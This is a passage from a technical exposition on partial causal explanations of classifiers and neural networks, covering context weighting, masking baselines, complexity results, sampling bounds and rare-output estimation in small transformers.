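The definitions also contain no rule for trading the quantities off against one another. Halpern and Pearl admit that they have no tools for handling the tension between probability, goodness and explanatory power. Two decades later, Halpern still treats the probability of an explanation and the frequency with which its conditions hold as separate ways for one explanation to be better than another, and gives no rule for weighing them against each other. We can discard any candidate that another one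 matches or beats on every count. In the filter, we can discard "a banned word" as a general explanation of flags because "a link and an unknown sender" has an equal score and a higher probability (0.87 against 0.22). We can't discard "a link" this way, because it is more probable by 0.02, although its sufficiency score is lower by 0.18. Most people would probably accept that loss of probability for that gain in sufficiency, but their preference doesn't come from the definitions.

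## Choosing which contexts count and how to weight them

Both scores of a partial explanation are averages over contexts, so they depend on which contexts are in K and how much weight each one gets. The definitions leave both choices to whoever writes the explanation. The message filter shows how much these choices can affect the scores. In the original example, half of all messages contained a link, 80% came from unknown senders and 10% contained a banned word. Suppose the same filter moves to a company where only 20% of messages come from unknown senders, and nothing else changes.

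If we put a link into every message there, the filter flags a message when its sender is unknown or it contains a banned word. This has probability 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28, so the sufficiency score of "it contains a link" falls from 0.82 to 0.28. For the necessity score, we need the flagged messages that contain a link. Those from unknown senders have probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and those from known senders with a banned word have probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. The link is part of a cause only for the unknown senders, so the necessity score is 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.714 instead of 0.976.

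| Explanation | (α, β) with 80% unknown senders | (α, β) with 20% unknown senders |
|---|---|---|
| Link | (0.976, 0.82) | (0.714, 0.28) |
| Unknown sender | (0.909, 0.55) | (0.909, 0.55) |
| Link and unknown sender | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Banned word | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The filter's rule is the same in both columns, but "the sender is unknown" scores worse than "it contains a link" on both measures under the original mix of messages and better on both under the new one. The unknown-sender scores don't change, because we compute them only for messages whose sender is unknown, or after making the sender unknown, so they don't depend on how common such senders are. At thresholds of (0.9, 0.8), the link qualifies as a partial explanation only if at least 78% of messages come from unknown senders, and the original mix was barely above that.

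The last two rows are full explanations. They hold in every context in K, so changing the weights can't affect them, but changing K can create or destroy a full explanation. If K contains only messages from unknown senders, the link by itself scores (1, 1). If K contains only messages from known senders, the link scores (0, 0.1), because it never causes a flag and the filter flags one message in ten for a banned word anyway. The sufficiency scores of 0.82 and 0.28 are weighted averages of 1 and 0.1. It would be more useful to tell a reader that a link always triggers a flag if the sender is unknown and never does otherwise, which is true at both companies. But splitting the average this way requires knowing that the link's effect depends on the sender.

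### Five options for a learned network

The filter has eight contexts, but a photo classifier has more possible inputs than anyone could list. There are at least five reasonable ways to choose among them.

| Contexts in K | What the scores tell us | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All possible inputs | Whether the stated facts guarantee the output, whatever else the input contains | With equal weights, nearly every input is noise |
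| The training distribution | How well the explanation holds for data like those the network learned from | Some combinations never occur in training |
| Deployment traffic | How often the explanation will hold for actual users | The traffic changes |
| Altered versions of one input | Which parts of this input the output depends on | The altered versions may look like nothing in the training data |
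| A set picked by an expert | Whether the explanation holds in the cases that matter for a decision | The network may not share the expert's assumptions |

Mothilal and colleagues took K to be all possible images, while Chockler and Halpern let it be any subset. Using all possible images is right for someone who wants a guarantee, which needs no weights, but it works poorly for a partial explanation. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, and almost all of them look like television static, so an equally weighted average mainly describes how the network labels static.

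Using the training distribution avoids this problem but can hide what the network does on other inputs. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, give a climate example of a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing. In winter the temperature never rises above freezing, so the winter data show no dependence, although the physical mechanism is the same all year. Someone who compared the seasons might wrongly conclude that the mechanism changes in spring. Similarly, many artificial neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so such a neuron will look irrelevant on any set of images that keeps its input below zero.

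The owner of a network can run it on any input, whereas a climate scientist can't set the temperature of a winter. So it makes sense to compute the scores on both training data and deployment traffic. If the scores differ, either the inputs or the network has changed, and running the old and new versions of the network on the same inputs will show which. More generally, Rabel and colleagues point out that a changed mechanism produces a testable discrepancy where two datasets overlap. Without overlap, it can look identical to a changed range of inputs.

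A person who asks about one particular picture usually wants to know about altered versions of that picture. Chockler and Halpern note that the output of most existing tools for explaining image labels fits their definition if the set of contexts K consists of the original image and all the ways of covering parts of it. Such an explanation covers only that picture, so a set of pixels that keeps the label "cat" when everything else is black may fail to produce that label when placed in a photograph of a street.

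Experts can narrow K using what they know about the subject. Chockler and Halpern suggest that someone explaining why a classifier found no cat in a seascape could ignore the sea, since cats don't live there. This makes the search easier, but it assumes the network also treats the sea as an unlikely place for a cat. A badly trained network might detect cats in the waves, and an explanation that leaves out the sea would miss that fault. It is safer for experts to choose K based on which cases matter to the user than on facts about the world that the network may not have learned.

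### Explaining an absence or a rare event

The choice of weights matters most when one output is much more common than the others. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour". Suppose a scan is labelled "no tumour", and a different value for one of its pixels helps to explain the label "tumour" in some other scan. The pixel's actual value then gets high scores as an explanation of "no tumour", although people would not accept one pixel as the reason to believe that a patient is healthy. The value's sufficiency score is high because the classifier outputs "no tumour" for nearly every scan, whatever the pixel's value. Its necessity score is high because changing this pixel together with some others would typically produce the label "tumour".

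To fix this, they propose taking the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and setting α and β both very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there.

A hypothetical example shows why both parts are needed. Suppose no scan has more than one tumour, and 30% of suspected patients' scans get the label "tumour": 20% because of site 1, 6% because of site 2, 3% because of site 3 and 1% because of site 4.

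| What we set to healthy values | β, suspected patients | β, general population (0.1% "tumour") |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | about 0.70 | about 0.999 |
| Site 1 | 0.90 | 0.9997 |
| Sites 1 and 2 | 0.96 | 0.9999 |
| Sites 1, 2 and 3 | 0.99 | 0.99997 |

The single pixel would meet a threshold of 0.99 in the general population, but among suspected patients it takes three sites to meet the same threshold. The necessity score has little effect on what qualifies in either population, because almost any pixel in the brain belongs to some minimal set of changes that would draw a tumour.

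Chockler and Halpern also suggest lowering β so that the explanation concentrates on the most suspicious regions, much as a radiologist would point to one or two places and say why they are harmless. But β has to stay above the ordinary probability of the output. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 selects site 1, but at 0.65 the single pixel qualifies again, because "no tumour" already has a probability of 0.70. Their other suggestions avoid this problem. One is to restrict K to images in which every unsuspicious region is white or some other neutral colour. Another is to use a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than the size of the smallest possible tumour, which leaves no room for one.

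In 2024 no tool could find such explanations. Existing tools rank pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel outranks the others. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), including Chockler, instead look for a change to a healthy scan that would make the classifier label it "tumour". Their program finds the most similar scan with that label and identifies the pixel values that were enough for the label there. It then moves the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values, one step at a time, and tries a larger rectangle if the label doesn't change. They tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative, and report that it changed the labels with smaller alterations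 than methods that use a second network to generate images.

The result concerns necessity for one scan, meaning that these pixels would have had to be different for the label to change. It doesn't show which healthy regions were enough to produce the label "no tumour". The edited scan need not look like any real disease, which Kelly and colleagues regard as an advantage for auditing. An auditor learns something about the classifier if a change that no doctor would call a tumour flips the label.

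### What to put in place of the missing parts

To test whether a cat's ears are enough for the label "cat", we have to keep the ears and replace the rest of the picture, usually with a single colour. But a network trained on ordinary photographs has had no examples of a pair of ears on a black background. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) points out that the network can't have learned from data what to output for such a picture.

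According to the same paper, the output then depends largely on the settings and random seed used in training, which readers don't expect an explanation to describe. Text has the same problem, since removing words can leave an ill-formed input on which a language model behaves erratically (*Finding Structure in Language Models*, 2024).

Researchers have tried many replacements. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares several families of them, which would treat the cat picture as follows:

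- A default value paints everything except the ears one colour.
- A uniform distribution gives every other pixel a random value.
- The product of marginals gives each pixel a value that is typical for its position, but chooses each one independently, so the result is still noise.
- The joint marginal distribution takes the rest of the picture from another real photograph, so the ears may end up on a bus.
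- The conditional distribution takes the rest from pictures that would plausibly go with these ears, which usually means the rest of a cat.

The sufficiency score as Chockler and Halpern define it corresponds to the joint marginal, which draws a context from K, then sets the stated facts and leaves everything else unchanged. The conditional distribution instead gives the probability of the output among inputs where the facts are already true, which is the first term of Gärdenfors's measure. The two agree when features are independent, as in the original filter. Suppose 96% of messages with a link come from unknown senders, compared with 64% of messages without one, and the overall share is still 80%. Adding a link to a random message still leads to a flag with probability 0.82, but a message that already has a link is flagged with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.964. The second probability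 is higher because it also reflects the association between links and unknown senders.

Conditional replacement produces more natural inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that some researchers consider it more informative for users, although it is harder to estimate and more prone to error. But it has a serious drawback for causal claims about the network, because if the program fills in the rest of the cat, the label "cat" no longer shows that the ears were enough.

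### How much the masking value changes the explanation

In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) measured the effect of the replacement colour. They used ReX, a program that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient for a label, on samples of 150 images. The table gives the average share of the image that an explanation had to include to keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2 are image classifiers, and ImageNet and PASCAL VOC are standard collections of photographs.

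| Covered pixels set to | ResNet-50, ImageNet | EfficientNet-V2, ImageNet | ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.97% | 17.40% | 4.60% |
| Average value | 13.04% | 17.35% | 4.53% |
| Minimum value | 20.27% | 18.29% | 13.26% |
| Maximum value | 21.84% | 18.54% | 5.92% |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing the masking value from zero to the maximum doubles the size of the explanation. On PASCAL VOC the minimum value gives by far the largest explanations, so the ranking of masking values by explanation size isn't stable. For EfficientNet-V2, the masking value seems to make little difference if we look only at size. Chanchal and colleagues also measured the overlap between explanations, from 0 for no shared pixels to 1 for identical sets. For EfficientNet-V2 on ImageNet, explanations found with different masking values had an average overlap of 0.65, so explanations of nearly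 equal size often contained different pixels. For ResNet-50 the average was 0.50. Part of that gap is due to size, since a set that covers 11% of an image can't score above 0.67 against one that covers 22%.

The same paper shows how the sufficiency score for fixed pixels depends on K. The researchers pasted each explanation onto 100 plain coloured backgrounds and onto 100 photographs of other things. The sufficiency score for each set of backgrounds is the share of these images to which the network gave the original label. It was much lower on the photographs, where even the best method reached only about 20% at the 90% confidence setting. On a plain background the network gives all labels similar, low probabilities, so a small patch can be enough to make the original label the most probable, whereas in a photograph that label has to beat the label of another object.

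But a plain or scrambled background isn't always neutral. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, fed a network images made up entirely of replacement values and found that, for most types of replacement, it still confidently predicted some class. They tried noise, blurring and shuffling as well as single colours, which may be why their result looks different. They also found that the replacements removing the most information pushed images furthest from what the network had seen in training. None of those they tested both removed a lot of information and kept images close to the training data.

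The choice of test affects which features look important even in a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output, on average, by the weight times the average noise, regardless of the feature's value. A feature with a large weight and a tiny value therefore looks unimportant under the first test and important under the second. Picard and colleagues prove that different explanation methods perform best under the two tests, even though the model's arithmetic is fully known.

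Sufficiency tests are more likely than necessity tests to use unnatural inputs. To test whether 11% of an image is sufficient, we cover the other 89%, but to test whether it is necessary, we cover only the 11%. Picard and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in two common quality measures. One adds the most important pixels to a blank image, and 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The other removes those pixels from the original image, and 80% of its score came from images close to the training data.

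Chanchal and colleagues propose a method that avoids masking values. It follows the covered region through the network and, at each stage, sets to zero the activations that depend only on covered pixels. Its explanations are mostly larger and keep their label on more backgrounds. For one picture of an ibex, it selected the head and horns, while the usual masking values selected small patches of background. A person would also choose the head and horns, but that isn't evidence that the network used them, since a network can recognise an ibex by its mountainside. The researchers prove that their method leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is covered, but this doesn't show that it works correctly when something is. The method also still uses zero as a replacement value, although it does so inside the network.

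Activations can be unnatural too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many common interventions push a network's internal states outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the network may then give the expected output for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows beforehand which successful interventions rely on such pathways. Until there is a reliable test, it is sensible to compute the scores with several replacements and report the range.

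### When the mechanism itself is uncertain

So far K has contained different inputs to one known system, but someone who can't run the system may also be unsure about its equations. Halpern and Pearl's general definition therefore lets K contain pairs (M, u) of a causal model and a context. An explanation is then a pair (ψ, X = x). The statement ψ narrows down the models by saying how things work, such as "prayers do not cause fires", and X = x states facts about the case, as before. For the pair to explain φ, X = x must be a cause of φ in every situation in K where X = x is true and the model satisfies ψ. The other conditions carry over from their basic definition.

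Their example is paresis, a disease that the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1959. It develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. In the model, a patient has paresis if he has syphilis (S = 1) and an unexplained disposition to paresis (U₂ = 1). A doctor who knows this model and sees a patient with paresis can infer both the syphilis and the disposition, so there is nothing left to explain. For someone who doesn't know the model, the explanation is the pair (ψ, S = 1), where ψ describes how paresis develops, because hearing only that the patient had syphilis would mean little to them.

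The newer two-part score describes paresis well. Relative to the whole population, syphilis has a necessity score of 1, because no patient would have paresis without it. Its sufficiency score is the share of people with the disposition, and that share is small.

One probability now measures how strongly a person believes in each model, and another measures how often something happens within a model. Halpern and Pearl allow the second kind to appear in the explanation itself, as in "with probability 0.9, working with asbestos causes lung cancer". Mixing the two kinds can produce misleading scores. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the filter uses the original rule, (A ∧ B) ∨ C, or a simpler rule, A ∨ C, under which a link from anyone triggers a flag. With the original mix of messages, the link's sufficiency scores are 0.82 under the first rule and 1 under the second, which average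 to 0.91. But neither filter flags 91% of messages with an added link. The person could find out which rule applies by sending one message with a link from a known sender and no banned word.

If such a test is impossible, for example because a company keeps its system closed, it is better to report a score for each candidate rule along with that rule's probability. The general definition also makes it easy to cheat. If someone chooses ψ to be "a link from anyone triggers a flag", the link alone counts as a full explanation of the flag, even if ψ is false. The reader therefore needs to see that ψ has only a 50% chance of being true.

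### When the true mechanism is on nobody's list

The probabilities in K add up to 1, so a mechanism nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero. An explanation can score (1, 1) relative to K and still be wrong if every model in K is wrong. More data may not help, because several rules may give the same outputs for all the messages people normally send.

Halpern and Pearl's model of the television without a picture includes a background variable for faults that nobody could name, which suggests a partial remedy. We can do the same with models by reserving a probability ε for "some mechanism not listed here". We don't know how the stated facts would behave under such a mechanism, so the sufficiency score becomes a range. If the listed models give a score of β₀, the true value lies between (1 − ε)β₀ and (1 − ε)β₀ + ε. For the filter, with β₀ = 0.82 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.74 to 0.84. The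 width of the range is ε, which is still a guess, but one that readers can see.

Running the system removes much of this problem for claims about inputs and outputs, because the true mechanism produces the results whether or not anyone has thought of it. But the model may still lack a variable. Suppose the filter also flags messages sent at night, and the model has no variable for the time. Two messages with the same values of A, B and C can then get different results. A single flagged message with neither a link nor a banned word refutes both of the rules above, however probable they seemed. If K reserves some probability for unlisted mechanisms, all the probability moves there. Otherwise, every model in K now has probability zero, and no score can be computed.

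## Estimating a score when the contexts cannot be listed

The message filter has three yes-or-no features and eight contexts, few enough to check by hand. Each further feature doubles the number, so n features give 2ⁿ contexts, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each. The number of possible images of that size has about 362,500 digits. The number of possible 300-token prompts, with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), has about 1,400 digits.

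Such a system has too many contexts to run them all when scoring an explanation. There are also too many candidate explanations, because any subset of the features might be the one we want, and K may leave out contexts that nobody thought of. Random sampling mostly solves the first problem, at least for the sufficiency score. It doesn't help us choose among the candidates, and no computation on the contexts in K can reveal which ones are missing.

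### How hard the exact problems are

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is in the class NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take very long. The hardest problems in NP are called "NP-complete". A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but most researchers believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP). The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to levels of harder problems. A first-level question has the form "is there a choice that works?", a second-level question has the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", and each further level adds another round.

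Deciding whether some facts are an actual cause is already hard in a single context. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the problem is NP-complete if every variable has two values, and at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if variables can have more. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz et al., 2014) shows that it is even harder under the 2005 version. Halpern reports that it is easier under his modified definition than under either of these. The older definitions require checking that the outcome survives many combinations of other changes, which is automatic under the modified definition because it holds a witness set at its actual values.

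For some systems, the modified definition makes the problem easy. Engineers use fault trees to show how component failures combine, through "and" and "or", to make a whole machine fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking whether a given set of failures is a cause is fast under the modified definition but NP-complete under the earlier ones. If a tree has no "not", repairing one component never breaks another, so holding anything at its actual value never helps and we can ignore witness sets. We can then check that a set is minimal by putting its members back one at a time. The message filter's rule has the same form.

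Explanations are computationally harder than causes because they involve many contexts. Eiter and Lukasiewicz determined how much harder in *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2003), using the older definitions with a single goodness score. The table gives their results for variables with more than two values.

| Task | Contexts given as a list | Contexts given by a rule |
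|---|---|---|
| Check a full explanation | Second level | Fourth level |
| Decide whether a full explanation exists | Third level | Not worked out |
| Check that goodness is at least α | Slightly harder than checking a full explanation | Believed to be outside the hierarchy |

With two-valued variables, the entries that name a level of the hierarchy drop by one level. If the contexts come as a list, computing the goodness takes one cause check per context, some addition and a division. But nobody can list the contexts of a learned network, so K has to be a rule, such as "every image that contains these ears". Adding up probabilities then means counting how many contexts satisfy a condition, and researchers believe this kind of counting is harder than any problem in the hierarchy.

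In a separate paper, Eiter and Lukasiewicz identify cases where the computation is fast if the contexts are listed. One is a causal tree, in which each variable influences only one other and has a limited number of inputs and values. Their method works back from the outcome to the candidate cause one variable at a time, recording which values would make a difference further on. The same approach works for a model with layers if each layer is narrow. A simple neural network has layers, but the number of combinations to record grows at least exponentially with a layer's width, so a layer of 512 units has far too many to record.

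In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study the search for a small explanation. They ask whether fixing some set of at most k input features at their values keeps the output with probability at least δ while the other features vary at random. The problem is hard because there are many candidate sets and computing the probability for even one is hard. They remove most of the second difficulty by requiring an answer only when the true probability is either at least δ or clearly below it. Sampling can distinguish these two cases.

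The search remains hard even then. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−a) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and a is any positive number, however small. In the worst case, then, we can't do much better than listing every feature, which is never off by more than a factor of d. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats this as the more practically relevant result, since few people need the very smallest set. The proofs are about logical circuits, but a neural network can reproduce any such circuit, so the problem is at least as hard for networks.

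### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast tool for finding small explanations will return needlessly long ones for some classifiers. A tool can do that and still work well on the classifiers people use. The theorems also don't prevent us from checking a candidate explanation. If a tool returns 500 pixels, we can estimate their sufficiency score without knowing how the tool found them. But we usually can't confirm that no smaller set would have done as well.

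Simpler models can avoid the difficulty. A decision tree classifies an input by testing its features in sequence, and every input follows exactly one path. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses this to compute the probability exactly, by counting the inputs on each path. In its example, two features have four possible values each and a third has two, which makes 32 inputs. Holding the third feature fixed leaves 16. Three paths lead to the original prediction and cover 3, 3 and 9 of these inputs, so the probability is 15/16, or 0.9375.

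Their method counts the inputs on a path by multiplying together the numbers of values that the path allows for each feature, so it never has to list the inputs. It assumes that the features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) extend the approach to naive Bayes classifiers, which add up separate evidence from each feature, and to several kinds of logical diagram. They find that small explanations are easy to compute in practice for all of these. A neural network has no such set of separate paths that is small enough to count.

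### Sampling the sufficiency score

To estimate β for a network, we draw a context from the context distribution, set the stated facts, run the network and record whether it gives the output. After n independent draws, the share of successes is the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that it is off by ε or more:

Pr(|estimate − β| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

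For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). To keep the error to at most 0.05, we need 738 samples, which we round up to 740. If we add a link to 740 random messages and the filter flags 607 of them, β is between 0.77 and 0.87 with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so 740 samples are also enough for an input with many features, such as a photograph.

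A more precise estimate needs more samples, about 18,400 for an error of at most 0.01. Confirming that the link's score of 0.82 exceeds a threshold of 0.80 takes about 4,600 samples. If the true score were exactly 0.80, no number of samples would settle whether it exceeds the threshold, so Wäldchen and colleagues exclude such borderline cases.

Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly wide intervals for scores near 0 or 1. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses a tighter interval, based on the Chernoff bound, for a similar purpose. With 740 samples and an estimate of 0.99, the Chernoff interval is 0.977 to 0.997, while Hoeffding's is 0.94 to 1.

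If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the explanation never fails in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So after 740 successes in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes in a row, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion, or about five weeks at 1,000 runs per second.

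These figures assume that we chose the explanation before drawing the sample. If a program tries 1,000 sets of pixels on the same 740 contexts and reports the best, that set's estimated score will probably be too high, because picking the highest score favors sets that the sample happens to overrate. The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on fresh contexts. Another is to use a larger sample: with about 2,120 contexts, all 1,000 estimates will simultaneously be within 0.05 of the true scores, with 95% confidence. Even for all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of 100 features, about 14,600 contexts would be enough, but we could not run the network on them for every subset.

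### Why the necessity score costs more

The necessity score covers only contexts in which the stated facts hold and the output occurs. In the original mix of messages, 41% contain a link and get flagged, so we need about 1,800 random messages to get 740 usable ones. The problem is worse for images, because no two photographs have the same pixels where the ears are. We have to sample altered versions of one picture or state the fact more loosely, as in "the ears are visible".

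Each usable context also needs its own search. We have to find out whether some stated fact belongs to a minimal set of changes that would prevent the output, and we don't know what else is in that set. With 20 independent yes-or-no features, there are about a million combinations of changes to try. For 740 contexts, that is about 776 million runs, compared with 740 runs for β. If the model has internal variables, we can change each one, hold it at its actual value or leave it alone, so 20 two-valued variables have about 3.5 billion combinations. For a fault tree, checking a given set is fast, but we still have to find the right set.

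An incomplete search can confirm that a fact is part of a cause, provided we also check that the set containing the fact is minimal. If the search finds nothing, the fact may still be part of a cause that the search missed. It is therefore more accurate to report the score as a range. Suppose that, of 740 usable contexts, a search confirms that the link is part of a cause in 650, proves that it isn't in 20, and leaves 70 undecided. The share is between 650/740 and 720/740, or 0.88 and 0.97. Sampling error widens this range to between 0.83 and 1.

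### Approximate search for actual causes

Until recently, programs for finding actual causes needed the system's equations, handled only two-valued variables and usually returned one cause. Reyd and colleagues aim to find all the causes by running the system. Their basic method, a beam search, needs a way to run the system under an intervention and a measure of how close the outcome is to disappearing. It first changes one variable at a time. If the outcome persists, it keeps the attempts that came closest to removing it (the number kept is the beam size) and adds one more variable to each, either changed or held at its actual value. Whenever the outcome disappears, it records the changed variables as a cause and ignores larger sets that contain them.

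In the Suzy and Billy example, the first step finds nothing. The second step finds Suzy's throw, with Billy's miss as the witness. It also finds that removing both throws saves the bottle, but discards this pair because Suzy's throw is already a cause.

A second method works backwards through the diagram of which variable influences which. It looks for causes among the variables that directly influence the outcome, then replaces them with the variables that influence those, and so on. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version of this method finds all the actual causes and nothing else. They tested both methods on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, which were small enough to find the right answers by checking every possibility.

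| Search | Models with all causes correct | Median number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, exact | 100% | 1,342 |
| Beam size 256 | 83% | 1,331 |
| Beam size 16 | 68% | 374 |
| Beam size 8, at most five steps | 63% | 200 |
| Backward search, exact | 100% | 938 |
| Backward search, one false influence added per variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Backward search, up to one real influence missing per variable | 40% | 256 |

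The last two rows suggest that someone unsure about the diagram should include too many influences rather than too few. The table also gives a rough idea of how many runs it would take to compute α for such models. With 740 contexts, the exact beam search needs about a million runs. The version with the fewest runs needs about 148,000, but it gets some causes wrong in more than a third of the models.

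The backward search did better on a larger model of a computer system in which several attackers try to steal a key. With ten attackers the model has over 100 variables, and the exact search found every cause in about 1.2 seconds and 60,000 runs. Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of this model suits the method.

They also handle systems that behave randomly, such as a chatbot that samples its replies. An intervention counts as removing the outcome if it lowers the outcome's probability below a chosen threshold. Their program samples each intervention only until its confidence interval is clearly above or below the threshold. This saved up to 37% of the runs in the key-stealing model, but none in the small random models when the budget was only 50 runs per intervention. The threshold mattered more than the confidence level. With 10% noise, lowering the threshold from 0.30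 to 0.15 reduced the share of fully solved models from 71% to 38%.

None of these tests involved a neural network. The methods need variables with a limited number of values. A neuron's activity can take any value in a range, so one would have to divide it into levels such as "low" and "high". Someone must also supply the measure of closeness. For a classifier, a natural choice would be the gap between the scores of the current label and the runner-up. The existing results don't show how many causes such a search would miss in a network with thousands of units.

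### Contexts too rare to sample

An explanation can score near 1 and still fail in rare contexts. If it fails in one context in a million, a sample of 30,000 has a 97% chance of containing no failure. But for a filter that handles a million messages a day, the explanation would fail about once a day, and an attacker who knew of the failing context could produce it at will. There are several ways to look for rare failures, and they give different kinds of evidence.

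| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A failure rate with a confidence interval | Needs about 3/p samples to rule out a rate above p |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of a very small failure rate | Gives zero or too low a rate if it misses the failures |
| Adversarial search | An actual failure | Finding none proves nothing |
| Formal verification | That no failure exists in a precisely defined set of inputs | Becomes hard for large networks and broad sets |

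Importance sampling draws contexts from a distribution in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference by weighting each draw. If p(x) is the original probability of a context and q(x) is its new probability, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose an explanation fails exactly when a message contains a certain word, which one message in a million does. We put the word into half of the messages, so each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. In 1,000 draws we expect about 500 failures, and 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 gives the right answer of one in a million. This is difficult in practice because we don't know which word to put in.

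Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their transformers were very small, with one, two or four layers and 512 numbers to represent each token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction. They chose tokens that are the top prediction for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times per type of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

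One of their importance-sampling methods uses gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output, to make helpful tokens more likely at each position. Another moves through possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, using an algorithm borrowed from work on finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Both did better than random sampling and better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to rare values. The best known of these extrapolation methods splits each recorded activity pattern into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 real patterns produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

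Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling fails if no search can find an input that triggers the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens for the rarest outputs, and the estimate is then zero. They also criticise the earlier comparison because it adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have in a real application.

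Their own method, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with many activity patterns and keeps those that come closest to producing the output. It then makes varied copies of those patterns and repeats the selection with a stricter standard. If a tenth survive each time, an event with a probability of one in a million takes six rounds. On the same kind of small transformers, splitting often did better than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be acceptable for a safety check. Splitting relies on a fitted distribution of activity patterns, so errors in the fit carry over to its estimate.

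Neither paper tested a model with more than four layers, and both defined the rare event as a single token. To apply the methods to explanations, we would define the event as "the stated facts hold but the output changes" and estimate its probability under intervention, which is 1 − β. For α, the event would be "none of the stated facts is part of a cause", and checking for it would again require a search in every context.

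Adversarial search ignores the weights and looks for a failure. One failure inside K is enough to show that an explanation isn't sufficient in every context, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, partly because different searches find different failures. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to resist one kind of search often does little to protect it against another.

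Formal verification tries to prove that no failure exists. A common approach replaces each input with a range and works out the range of every unit in turn. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − y) must be between 0 and 1.2. If the lowest possible final score for "cat" is above the highest possible final score for every other label, then β is exactly 1 for all inputs in those ranges. The ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation does not track how values depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, it gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Verifiers can divide the inputs into smaller regions to get tighter ranges, but the number of regions can grow exponentially.

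Proving certainty is in one way easier than computing a probability. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, checking whether a set of features always preserves the output is in a lower complexity class than checking whether it does so with probability at least δ, for δ below 1. A single counterexample can settle the first question, while the second requires counting. A verifier can still help with a partial explanation. If it proves that the output never changes in regions that make up 97% of the context distribution, then β is at least 0.97. However, this requires a mathematical description of K. "Every covered pixel is between black and white" is such a description, but it includes all the images that look like static. We usually care about the photographs that users will upload, which nobody can describe as ranges of pixel values.

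### Contexts that nobody included

All of these methods estimate a score over the context distribution we give them. Wu and Hilton's random inputs, for example, included strings of unrelated Spanish tokens, and a rate measured on those may not match the rate on Spanish text that people write. An estimate can therefore be very precise but describe the wrong contexts, and drawing more samples from the same distribution won't reveal the problem.

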